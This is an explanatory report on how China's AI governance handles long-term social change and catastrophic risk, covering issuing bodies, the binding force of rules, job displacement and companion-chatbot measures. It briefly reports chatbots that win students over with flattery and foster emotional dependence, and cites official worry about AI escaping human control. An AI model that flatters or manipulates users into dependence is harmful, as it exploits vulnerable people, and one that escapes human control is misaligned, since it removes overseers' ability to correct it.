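# How China's AI governance addresses long-term social and catastrophic risks

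## Who makes AI policy in China and how binding each document is

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through Communist Party decisions, development plans, ministry rules, technical standards and advisory frameworks. As of early November 2026 it had no general AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report on official plans to speed one up. Two long-range concerns recur in these documents. One is long-term social transformation, the slow change that AI brings to work, relationships, education, culture and who makes decisions. The other is catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm from, for example, a mass-casualty weapon built with AI's help or an AI system that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. Chinese officials call the second example loss of control (失控).

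How much a Chinese AI policy document constrains a company depends on who issued it and its legal form. A company can be fined or shut down for breaking a ministry rule but not, at least on paper, for ignoring an advisory framework. Much of what Chinese bodies have published about AI catastrophe is in advisory frameworks.

### The issuing bodies

The Communist Party of China (CPC) stands above the state. Article 3 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, places all lawmaking under Party leadership. The Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, sets direction through broad resolutions and its proposals for each five-year plan. Its *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) is the most important one here. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*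 reports that the resolution contains 300 reform measures with a deadline of 2029. One of these measures is a supervision system for AI.

The National People's Congress (NPC) and, for most purposes, its smaller Standing Committee pass China's laws. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee amended 15 laws, including the emergency response law, and ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank just below laws. It also issues policy opinions and plans, such as the 2017 national AI plan.

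The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, is the body AI companies deal with most day to day. It is both a state and a Party body, because the same office serves the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. In Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it the Party's "cyber watchdog" and dates its campaign to tighten control over companies' algorithms to guiding opinions from 2021. The CAC policed online information before it regulated AI, and its first AI rules reflect that concern.

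Two economic bodies put more emphasis on growth. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the technology industry, co-signs many of the CAC's rules and runs a research institute that publishes on AI risk. Its minister, Li Lecheng, lost the post at the same November session. The other body is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. At a July 2026 briefing, its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised faster work on an AI law and praised the trillion-parameter models of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. An announcement like this from the economic planner suggests that growth strongly influences the drafting, though it doesn't establish who is writing the law.

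TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, is the least visible of these bodies but has written the most about extreme risks. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration but in practice works under the CAC's guidance. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, describes TC260's job as turning policy from the top into something that industry professionals can follow. Since 2024 TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework each September, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) argues that the CAC stopped rushing out binding rules after its 2023 rules on generative AI and kept its influence through these annual updates. This is partly right, but in March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued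 binding rules on labelling AI-generated content.

### The ladder of documents

Chinese law is fairly exact about which documents the state can punish a company for ignoring. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) lists the kinds of document that may create penalties, and Article 16 bars all other kinds from doing so. The State Council's notice on carrying out that law, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), confirms that a penalty clause in any lesser administrative document is void.

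No agency can fine a company for failing to follow a Party decision or state plan, such as the 2024 resolution or the 2017 plan. Officials must act on these documents, however, and a Party decision usually affects companies later, through a rule, a subsidy or an inspection.

Laws can impose any kind of penalty, and only a law can take away someone's liberty. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences lists the statutes that already apply to AI: the civil and criminal codes, the data and personal information laws, and the Cybersecurity Law, which has a new clause on AI. A law does not always impose duties on companies, though. That clause assigns tasks to the state, such as supporting research and monitoring risks, so a developer could not easily break it.

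State Council administrative regulations can impose any penalty short of detention, but Zhi's inventory contains no such regulation devoted to AI. Provinces and larger cities may legislate on many matters that national law does not yet cover, and their regulations can also carry penalties.

Most binding AI rules are departmental rules, one level down, usually titled "measures" or "provisions". One reason is that they are quicker to make. A bill before the Standing Committee normally goes through three readings, whereas the Legislation Law requires only that a ministry approve a rule at its own meeting and that its head sign it. Chinese policymakers have turned this into a doctrine called agile governance (敏捷治理), which favors small, frequent and adjustable rules over one fixed statute. When a subject falls under several ministries, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or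 write a rule jointly, so AI rules tend to have several signatories.

Departmental rules can be made quickly, but ministries have limited power to impose duties and penalties through them. A rule can add to anyone's duties only if it is based on a higher law, regulation or State Council decision. If a higher law already punishes the conduct, the ministry may specify the penalty within the range that law allows. Otherwise, it can issue only a warning, a public criticism or a fine. The State Council caps these fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 yuan if the breach involves life, health or financial security and causes harm. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to set a higher limit. Because these sums are trivial for a large AI developer, a departmental rule's force comes mainly from the higher laws it invokes and the regulator's power to decide whether a service may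 operate.

Zhi wants the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment raised to a higher legal level, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. His Chinese text classes the current rules as departmental rules (规章). The English version, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), calls them "administrative regulations", which rank one level higher. Such errors are common in English accounts and make Chinese AI rules seem to carry more legal weight than they do.

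A separate statute, the NPC Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2017), governs standards. Mandatory national standards cover health, the safety of life and property, national security, the environment and basic economic needs. Companies may not sell products or provide services that fail to meet these standards. Those that do face civil liability, penalties under product and consumer law, a mark on their credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution.

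Recommended standards are voluntary, and the state "encourages" their adoption, but they can still gain force in two ways. First, a company must announce which standards it follows, and it faces civil liability if its products or services don't meet them. Second, a provider that departs from a standard tied to a regulation has to persuade officials that it meets the regulation in another way. For example, the China Media Project notes that after the CAC issued its 2023 generative AI rules, TC260 published standards on how to build a "clean" training dataset, free of sensitive political content.

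Frameworks are the least binding of these documents and carry no penalty. The China Media Project called the first one a roadmap, or even a wishlist. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, discussed the 2026 edition in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said the Framework isn't compulsory, but officials can measure a company against it when they supervise it. He cited no case in which a regulator had done so.

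The main documents since 2017 stand on very different rungs.

| Date of issue | Document | Issuer | Binding force on companies | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | None directly; guides officials | Goals for AI up to 2030, with early plans for law and ethics |
| December 2021 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | CAC and three other agencies | Binding departmental rule | Duties for services that rank or recommend content |
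| November 2022 | Provisions on deep synthesis | CAC, MIIT and the police ministry | Binding departmental rule | Duties for synthetic images, audio, video and text |
| July 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI services | CAC and six other agencies | Binding departmental rule | Duties for services open to the public |
| July 2024 | Resolution of the third plenum | Party Central Committee | None directly; guides officials | Calls for an AI supervision system |
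| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | None | First edition of the risk catalogue |
| March 2025 | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | CAC and three other agencies | Binding rule, with a mandatory standard | Visible and hidden labels |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | State Council | None directly; guides officials | Spread of AI through the economy and society |
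| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 | None | Finer risk classes and principles for grading them |
| October 2025 | Proposal for the 2026–2030 plan | Party Central Committee | None directly; guides officials | Faster AI innovation and more computing power |
| October 2025 | Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law | NPC Standing Committee | Binding law, but the AI clause addresses the state | Support for AI research, ethics norms and risk monitoring |
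| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | None | New material on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves |

### Two meanings of *anquan*

The Framework's title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security. In English, safety usually means freedom from accidents, and security means protection from attackers or from threats to the state. Older compounds have standard translations, such as "food safety" for *shipin anquan* and "national security" for *guojia anquan*, but there is no standard translation of *anquan* for AI.

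The Party's 2024 resolution says in a short sentence that China will establish a 人工智能安全监管制度, a system for supervising AI *anquan*. The China Media Project translated this as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", while Bloomberg's (2024) summary called it an "AI security supervision system". "Safety" suggests inspectors who check whether AI systems malfunction or slip out of control, whereas "security" suggests protecting the state against hackers, leaks and hostile content. The Chinese allows both readings, so a reader who has only one of the translations will think the Party made a narrower commitment than it did.

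Professional translators also switch between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a legal news notice on the first Framework, uses "safety" in its headline and "Security" in the document's title a line later. The bilingual cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates the same two characters as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The Framework's first principle is to hold the *anquan* bottom line and act promptly on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and the survival of humanity, so the word covers concerns ranging from consumer protection to extinction. A Chinese official who calls AI *anquan* a priority could therefore be worried about runaway machines, foreign spies or forbidden speech, and readers have to work out which from the surrounding text.

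### What makes regulation heavy-handed or light-touch

Writers on Chinese AI policy often call it heavy-handed, meaning that the state imposes binding duties and checks compliance, frequently before release. Others call it light-touch, meaning that it relies on voluntary guidance, standards and correction after the fact. Each label combines four features that can vary separately.

The ladder ranks documents by how binding they are, but rules also differ in when they let regulators intervene. Under a filing procedure (备案), a provider submits its algorithm or service to the regulator, in some cases before launch, and officials can then delay a product that has harmed nobody. A rule that imposes a fine after an accident may be equally binding, but it leaves the company to decide whether to launch. In Framework 3.0, TC260 leans towards tolerance at the early stage, with regulatory "sandboxes"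 (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and room for developers to make and correct mistakes.

A rule's scope matters as much as its binding force. Chinese rules mostly apply to types of service, such as recommendation algorithms or public chatbots, so a strict rule on public chatbots may not cover a powerful model that a company runs only in its own laboratory. Zhi defends this piecemeal approach in Legal Daily, arguing that uses of AI differ so much between industries that a single statute would end up as vague principles, while separate rules can fit each problem. This argument is stronger for harms from a particular use, such as a biased hiring tool, than for dangers that come from a model's general abilities wherever it runs.

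Officials have discretion over whom to punish and how hard, though the State Council has narrowed it on paper. In a 2021 notice, it told agencies to publish scales for their penalties, forbade targets for fines and condemned sudden enforcement campaigns. First offenders may go unpunished if the harm was slight and they put it right promptly. Under later guidelines, summarised in a legal commentary on Mondaq, the top of a fine's range should be no more than ten times the bottom, with exceptions for matters such as health and financial security.

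These limits apply to the penalties officials impose, and do little about the violations they overlook. The deep synthesis provisions of 2022 required digital watermarks on AI-generated video. Nearly two years later, Alex Colville of the China Media Project found that companies were following the requirement inconsistently and that the authorities seemed to be overlooking this for the time being. Some of the big AI video companies were offering to remove the watermark for paying subscribers.

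## Long-term social transformation as a goal and as a risk

Chinese planners have said since 2017 that they want AI to change society. In the New Generation AI Development Plan of July that year, the State Council promised an "intelligent society" (智能社会), with AI in schools, hospitals, elderly care, courts, transport and policing. By 2030, the intelligent society was to show clear results, and China was to be the world's main center of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion).

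The plan lists AI's social risks in a single sentence, which says AI might change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, with deep effects on government, economic security and social stability. The State Council wanted a first set of laws and ethical norms by 2025 and a fuller one by 2030, so officials expected to write the rules while the change was already under way. Elsewhere in the plan, they also called AI irreplaceable for keeping society stable, because it could detect threats to public safety and shifts in group psychology early.

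The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 call for AI to spread through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The target for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications is above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered a new stage of the intelligent economy and intelligent society.

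The opinions also predict that AI will bring "deep changes to relations of production", as translated in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). In Marxist theory, relations of production are the arrangements that determine who owns, who works and who gets the proceeds, and changes in them drive history. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, argues that the opinions also make artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) a national goal. Many other commentators read them as a plan to put existing AI to work. On either reading, the State Council expects most people to be using AI agents within five years.

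The social passages of AI Plus are mostly hopeful. The State Council wants AI to help teachers move from passing on knowledge to building students' abilities. It also wants AI to strengthen relationships and provide comfort and companionship, in what it calls a warmer intelligent society. More cautiously, it tells officials to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation towards creating jobs, and it asks scholars to study AI's deeper effects on human cognition, judgment and ethics. The document sets numerical targets for AI adoption but not for these social effects.

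The Party's October 2025 proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) continues this program. It calls for fully implementing AI Plus, combining AI with industry, culture, public welfare and social governance, and improving the monitoring of new technology's effects on employment. The government's annual work report in March 2026 made the "smart economy" a goal, according to China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026). In that article, Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, expected agents that offer "emotional value" to be among the first to reach consumers.

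### Social harms in the three Frameworks

TC260's Frameworks contain the most detailed official account of AI risks, which they now sort into three classes. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, application risks come from its use, and derivative risks, which official English texts also call "secondary", are wider effects on society and humanity. Framework 1.0 covered only inherent and application risks. Framework 2.0 added derivative risks, such as challenges to employment and ethics, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

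TC260 mentioned social change only briefly in the first edition. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, quotes a passage about AI "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and so challenging the traditional social order. On this wording, the danger lay in people's attitudes, so a young person who no longer wanted a factory job or a child was as much a part of the problem as a worker who had lost a job to a machine.

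A year later, TC260 wrote in Framework 2.0 that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished", and that demand for traditional labor falls significantly as a result. This is blunt for a body that works under a Party regulator, and Sheehan and Singer call it a marked upgrade on the earlier "brief and ambiguous" reference. On education, TC260 had previously raised changing views, but it now warned that reliance on AI could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". It also added concerns about the ethics of biological and genetic research, the strain that AI infrastructure puts on natural resources, and emotional dependence on systems that imitate people.

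*基于 AI“情绪价值”功能风险审视的高校网络思政治理* (2026), by Peking University officials Jiang Guangxue and Zheng Fangyuan, gives one reason why emotional dependence on chatbots worries the Party. It describes students who treat chatbots as a mentor in life and as a "tree hole", a Chinese expression for a confidant who keeps secrets. In its account, the chatbots win students over with flattery and make up for missing human contact. Jiang and Zheng worry about the students' wellbeing, but they also see a challenge to universities' ideological and political work. Their remedies include specialized models that universities control. Comforting lonely students is partly the job of political counsellors at Chinese universities, so even a harmless chatbot that does this competes with the Party for influence.

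TC260's *Framework 3.0* defines derivative risks as AI's effects on social structure, the natural environment, cultural patterns and ethical norms, up to and including escape from human control. The definition therefore extends beyond the more familiar worry about social order. TC260 also lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the application risks of companion and nursing robots. Linking these risks to a product makes it clearer who has to act, because a manufacturer can change a robot's design, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for an increase in loneliness across society.

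Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, but the growing list doesn't show that Beijing gives them much weight. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with effects on labor a secondary concern. They expect these priorities to last.

### An essay on human judgment

On 15 July 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), an essay on the slower kind of harm. The essay has no legal force, but "Wen Ping" is a pen name used for commentary, which suggests that it expresses more than one writer's opinion.

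The essay asks whether people will give up their own judgment and follow AI predictions as these improve, and whether human work will shrink to labeling data and tidying up processes for machines. The plans mostly don't address these questions. The essay criticizes the view that algorithms can and should run business, society and institutions, which it traces to a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency. It draws instead on Marx, for whom a machine embodies human powers and should never come to dominate the people who made it. The essay argues that AI remains stored-up labor and an extension of human intellect, however large the computing cluster.

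The essay then describes how people could lose their standing without any machine rebelling. People begin to describe personal growth in "parameters", know one another through user profiles and weigh friendships by what they put in and get out. Worse, AI decides who receives information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor question how it works. The essay describes a society in that state as "a giant testing ground for algorithmic optimization".

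To prevent this, the author wants faster lawmaking, ethics review from research to use, clear liability for companies and better public understanding of AI. The essay also draws on classical Chinese thought, including Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a person shouldn't be reduced to one function. It closes with Xi Jinping's warning to scientists a week earlier that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly evident.

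Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, discusses a *Qiushi* essay from the same week that is very probably this one. She argues that, taken at face value, it suggests the Party is leaning towards a broad idea of human control, one that includes preserving people's judgment and power as well as keeping machines obedient. She is right to add "at face value", because the essay assigns duties to companies and developers and lessons to the public but doesn't discuss the decisions that the state hands to algorithms. Bitter Winter's *Magnifica Humanitas and Xi Jinping's Thought on AI* finds the same omission in another Party essay.

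### Can the state steer the change?

The plans and the *Qiushi* essay imply an argument that no official text lays out in full. In this argument, AI is a tool, so its effects on society depend on the people who use it and the rules they follow. It also assumes that the state can foresee and steer those effects, and that wide adoption makes society more stable. China should therefore spread AI quickly and correct its side effects along the way. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the industry ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, comes close to this conclusion when it describes AI Plus as a flywheel of innovation and use that needs a "safety core".

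Several Chinese scholars doubt that AI is a tool. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, published in a leading Chinese academic journal, Yang Qingfeng (2025) of Fudan University criticizes the idea that AI develops smoothly from narrow tools to superintelligence. Yang argues that one break occurs when a tool becomes an agent, and another when advanced agents come to know things in their own right. Similar views appear outside academia. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), Zhu Konglin describes AI as moving from an algorithm that passively follows instructions to a machine that actively makes decisions. TC260 also observes in *Framework 3.0* that AI has gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

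Zhu nevertheless holds that AI must always serve people and never dominate them, and the *Qiushi* essay gives the same reply. It calls for technology to "return to its place as a tool", so its claim is about how people should treat AI. That answers Yang but weakens the larger argument. If AI stays a tool only when laws, companies and habits keep it one, planners must secure that condition before they can cite AI's being a tool as a reason to expect fast adoption to be safe. Johnson also quotes AI Plus's vision of "human–machine symbiosis" in social governance, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI as a tool because symbiosis usually describes a relationship between living things.

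Much of the leadership's public case rests on the premise that the state can foresee and steer AI's effects. The China Media Project reads official messaging since the summer of 2026 as a guarantee from the leadership that AI will develop in a beneficial, safe and fair way. The state's record on foresight is mixed. In 2017 the State Council correctly identified risks to employment, ethics and privacy, but it did not list people becoming attached to chatbots. *Framework 2.0* included this risk eight years later, when students were already confiding in chatbots. In the preface to *Framework 3.0*, TC260 even raises the possibility that the speed and direction of AI's development will exceed what people can predict and control.

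Governments face a further difficulty when they use AI to steer social change. *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance* (2026), an article in a Chinese journal of the philosophy of science, identifies four paradoxes in government by algorithm: uncertainty, trade-offs between values, self-fulfilling prophecy and the removal of politics from political choices. As an example of self-fulfilling prophecy, a system might predict that a town will decline, leading officials to move investment elsewhere. If the town then declines, the prediction looks accurate, and nobody learns whether the money would have saved it.

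Defenders of the Chinese approach can answer that steering doesn't require much foresight, because under agile governance officials can soon correct a rule that turns out badly. Wen Yuheng says in China Daily that safeguards should change with the risks that appear, rather than hold to a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This is a good answer for harms that show up early and that a new rule can undo, such as a manipulative chatbot, which a regulator can order a company to change within weeks. But if a generation has failed to learn certain skills or has had fewer children, a later rule can't reverse that loss.

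Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, makes a related criticism in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. He argues that existing work on AI safety concentrates on processes and their immediate results and neglects the later effects of those results. He proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and measures to avoid passing the burdens of energy consumption, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of social ties to future generations. These proposals would require officials to act before the damage was clear, which is harder to reconcile with a policy of tolerance at the early stage.

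Adoption targets make correction even harder. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarizes earlier research on AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and used the uncertainty to justify state leadership. The earlier research also described a lock-in, in which past investments and promises create pressure to deliver results. The Chinese government is therefore not alone in its confidence that the state can lead the change. But an official who has to reach 90% adoption by 2030 has a strong reason to put off dealing with signs of social harm.

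**Wide adoption supports stability.** Johnson argues that spreading AI through the economy gives the Party commercial value and political legitimacy. Sheehan and Singer add that officials hope it will ease deflation and the burden of an aging population. A country with fewer workers and more pensioners may need machines just to maintain its standard of living.

The main objection concerns speed. *AI带来的最大风险，200位AI专家及经济学家联名警告* (Pan Zhan, 2026) describes for Chinese readers a statement organized by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and signed by more than 200 economists and AI experts, including 16 winners of the Nobel prize in economics. The signatories thought AI's effect might exceed that of the industrial revolution, and the article warns that large shifts in employment could come within a few years, leaving workers little time to retrain. The signatories wanted incentives for systems that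 help workers rather than replace them, rules for how AI is used, and better training, education and social insurance, but they didn't ask governments to restrain AI. They argued that adoption can raise living standards and still leave many ordinary workers behind if governments trust the market to adjust.

Evidence of the feared disruption was still limited in early 2026. According to The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found no overall effect on employment, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Small national job losses may hide a political problem if they fall mainly on new graduates. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC elites voice AI-skepticism* reports that some Chinese elites also worry about uncoordinated deployment, threats to the workforce, social risks and growth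 that might never arrive.

The best reply is that adoption and protection can advance together, and that a slow rollout would also cause instability by weakening growth. This is plausible, but it makes stability depend on how well China funds retraining and social insurance. Under AI Plus, China has promised skills training and assessments of the risk to jobs. A 70% adoption rate in 2027 would measure how far devices and agents had spread, but not whether displaced workers had found other work.

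### When people gradually hand over their decisions

A harder case is a hypothetical county where people come to depend on AI without any accident, crime or mass layoffs. Students draft their essays with AI, patients accept its first diagnosis, graduates let it pick which jobs to apply for, and local officials approve its ranking of which villages should get new roads. Every system works as designed and usually gives better advice than the person would have found alone. After twenty years, though, few people can do these things unaided, and fewer still can tell when the advice is bad.

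In *大模型时代的思维外包与"心智健身房"构想*, Lou Tingjian (2026) of Tsinghua University calls this "cognitive outsourcing". Lou argues that mental abilities weaken when people don't use them, especially those for planning and self-control, and that a technology built to minimize effort will spread this weakness through society. One proposed remedy is a "mental gymnasium", where people deliberately practice thinking without help. Lou expects mainly the elite to take up such exercise, splitting society into a "cognitive aristocracy" that commands AI and a dependent class whose minds decline. The decline of unused skills is familiar, but the new class system is conjecture. It is still a useful warning about the *Qiushi* essay's hope for better public understanding of AI, because educated people may well gain the most from lessons about it.

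In *如果AI代替我们来思考*, a column in the overseas edition of People's Daily, Wang Meihua (2026) accepts that the abacus, the calculator and the search engine freed people from drudgery, but argues that generative AI is the first tool to step in for creation and critical thought. She compares skipping the struggle with a difficult book to eating bread that someone else has chewed, which feeds you but builds no muscle. A calculator's answers are also easier to check. Someone who has forgotten long division can use a second calculator, but a patient who has never weighed up medical advice has no such simple way to test what an AI recommends.

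Official documents cover the case unevenly. It fits *Framework 3.0*'s category of derivative risks, which includes effects on social structure, culture and ethics. It isn't an inherent risk, because the technology isn't faulty, or an application risk, which TC260 ties to misuse, abuse and malicious use. TC260 had already raised the student's version in *Framework 2.0*, when it warned about independent learning. AI Plus treats the effect on judgment as a subject for research. The *Qiushi* essay comes closest to covering the whole case, but it isn't binding.

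The safeguards fit the case less well than the definitions do. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 calls for human control at critical stages of an AI system so that people keep the final decision. People in the imaginary county do keep it, since the official still signs the list of villages and the patient still consents to treatment, but neither has any independent basis for refusing. TC260's method of grading risks has a similar gap. The grade depends on the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is used. A popular and capable medical assistant could score high on all three, but none of them measures whether its users could still manage without it.

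In *走向人机共生的精神文明新形态*, Xiang Jiuyu (2026) of Wuhan University welcomes the official ideal of a new civilization in which people and machines think, feel and create together. Xiang also warns of a "reversal of sovereignty", in which machines could come to direct human development as dependence deepens and machines enter into the process of thinking itself. Both outcomes begin with people relying on AI for more of what they do, so an agent adoption rate above 90% in 2030 would be consistent with either. To tell them apart, officials would also have to test what people can still do and judge on their own.

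## Rules on jobs, companion chatbots and ethics review

The imaginary county would probably break no Chinese rule, but officials have tools that apply to parts of its problem: employment policies, a binding rule on companion chatbots, ethics committees for AI research and a network of sites for social experiments. Most of these tools are hard to apply to a harm that builds up over ten years, because the duties they create usually start with an event such as a dismissal, a product launch or a user in crisis.

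### Workers displaced by AI

In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised a policy document on AI's effects on employment. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* reported that the document would include support for key industries. The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights* reported that the ministry also said it would speed up work on a system for monitoring those effects. PolicyCN's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* observed that Chinese AI governance lacked systematic early warning for effects on jobs.

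The State Council took up monitoring in June 2026, when its employment plan for 2026–2030 called for tracking how AI creates and destroys jobs, according to The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs*. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the plan treats a widening mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs as the main problem in the job market. Retraining can fix such a mismatch, but it helps much less if AI lowers overall demand for labor, a risk TC260 had raised in Framework 2.0.

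The most detailed text came on 23 October 2026, when the State Council's General Office published opinions on "employment-friendly" development in response to AI. This was probably the document the labor ministry had promised, though a higher body issued it. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks in six areas, including a mechanism to assess the employment risks of AI adoption, early warning of those risks and changes to how income is distributed. According to Xinhua's Chinese summary, labor departments are to coordinate the work together with the economic planners, who also promote AI.

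According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the opinions say officials should introduce AI first where labor is short or the work is dangerous, and carefully manage its scope, pace and intensity in labor-intensive industries. Displaced workers should receive career advice, training, help finding a job and, if they qualify, their full unemployment benefit on time. The opinions also encourage companies to warn affected staff before deploying AI on a large scale, but companies can ignore this because the document guides officials and carries no penalties for employers.

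China's government has promised to manage the pace of AI, which is unusual for a government that also wants 90% adoption by 2030. Local officials now have both instructions, but neither Xinhua nor Yicai Global reports a numerical target for managing the pace.

Workers' strongest protection comes from ordinary labor law. Under the Labor Contract Law, an employer may dismiss someone, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Some employers have argued that AI is such a change. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the case of a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in early 2024, abolished his department and dismissed him late that year. In December 2025, arbitrators in Beijing ruled that adopting AI was a business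 choice rather than an uncontrollable event.

A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in April 2026, after a technology firm automated a quality assurance supervisor's job and dismissed him. Fortune (2026) reported that the court found no downsizing or operating difficulties, and nothing that made it "impossible to continue the employment contract". In a separate statement, the court said that companies can't unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress. The Next Web interprets both rulings as requiring firms to retrain or reassign workers before dismissing them.

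The rulings have limited reach. Chinese courts don't treat published cases like these as binding precedent, although employers' lawyers read them. Article 41 of the Labor Contract Law also separately allows collective layoffs on the ground of "major technological innovation" if the company still has too many staff after changing their contracts. The company must explain the situation to the union or the staff 30 days ahead, hear their opinions and report its plan to the labor authorities. A supervisor dismissed alone may therefore have a better case than a whole department laid off together. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, Fei and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs.

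Dismissal law does not protect people who were never hired. A firm that stops recruiting junior staff breaks no contract, but if most firms do so for ten years, an occupation loses its entry level. The new monitoring could detect this if it tracked vacancies for new graduates by occupation. National totals probably won't show it, because urban unemployment, which averaged 5.2% in 2025 according to China Daily, could hold steady while junior coding jobs disappeared. Counts of new AI jobs leave out the losses too. Xinhua cites a 789% rise in AI-related postings on the recruitment platform Maimai, but gives no figure for the jobs that AI removed.

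Some changes will happen too fast for a system that officials are still designing. Fortune reported that the number of live-action short dramas made for phones was about 75% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while producers increasingly used generative AI.

Chinese experts disagree about how to respond to AI before its effect on jobs is clear. In Yicai Global's report, Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences calls AI's impact highly uncertain and wants institutions ready before it arrives. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a center under the economic planning agency, suggests regulating unnecessary job displacement that brings no social benefit. Cai's advice is easier to follow because better social insurance is useful in any downturn, while Wei's requires someone to decide which automation has no social benefit.

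Wang Song of the Central Party School is less worried. Wang considers the "Engels' pause", a period of the industrial revolution when output rose but wages stagnated, a temporary phase caused by relations of production rather than by machines. But the pause in Britain lasted roughly half a century, longer than most people's working lives.

### What companion chatbots must do

The CAC's rule on companion chatbots is much stricter than anything in the employment documents. The agency published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. They are a departmental rule that binds companies directly.

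A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) traces the draft to Framework 2.0, in which TC260 had listed addiction to human-like AI products as a risk. This advisory concern became a binding duty about ten months later, which is good evidence that the Frameworks can influence regulation. The commentary also notes that China hadn't yet had an incident as widely publicized as those in the United States when the CAC acted.

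The measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and study tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

Before any user is in trouble, providers must ask users for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact. They may not aim to replace human company, control users psychologically or make them dependent. Nor may they flatter users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers have further duties that depend on what they observe.

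| Situation | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, and stop promptly when the user asks to leave |
| Every two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Show a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that AI generated the content |
| Extreme mood swings | Generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
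| Clear signs of self-harm, suicide or another threat to life, or a serious financial loss | Intervene with suitable help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact |

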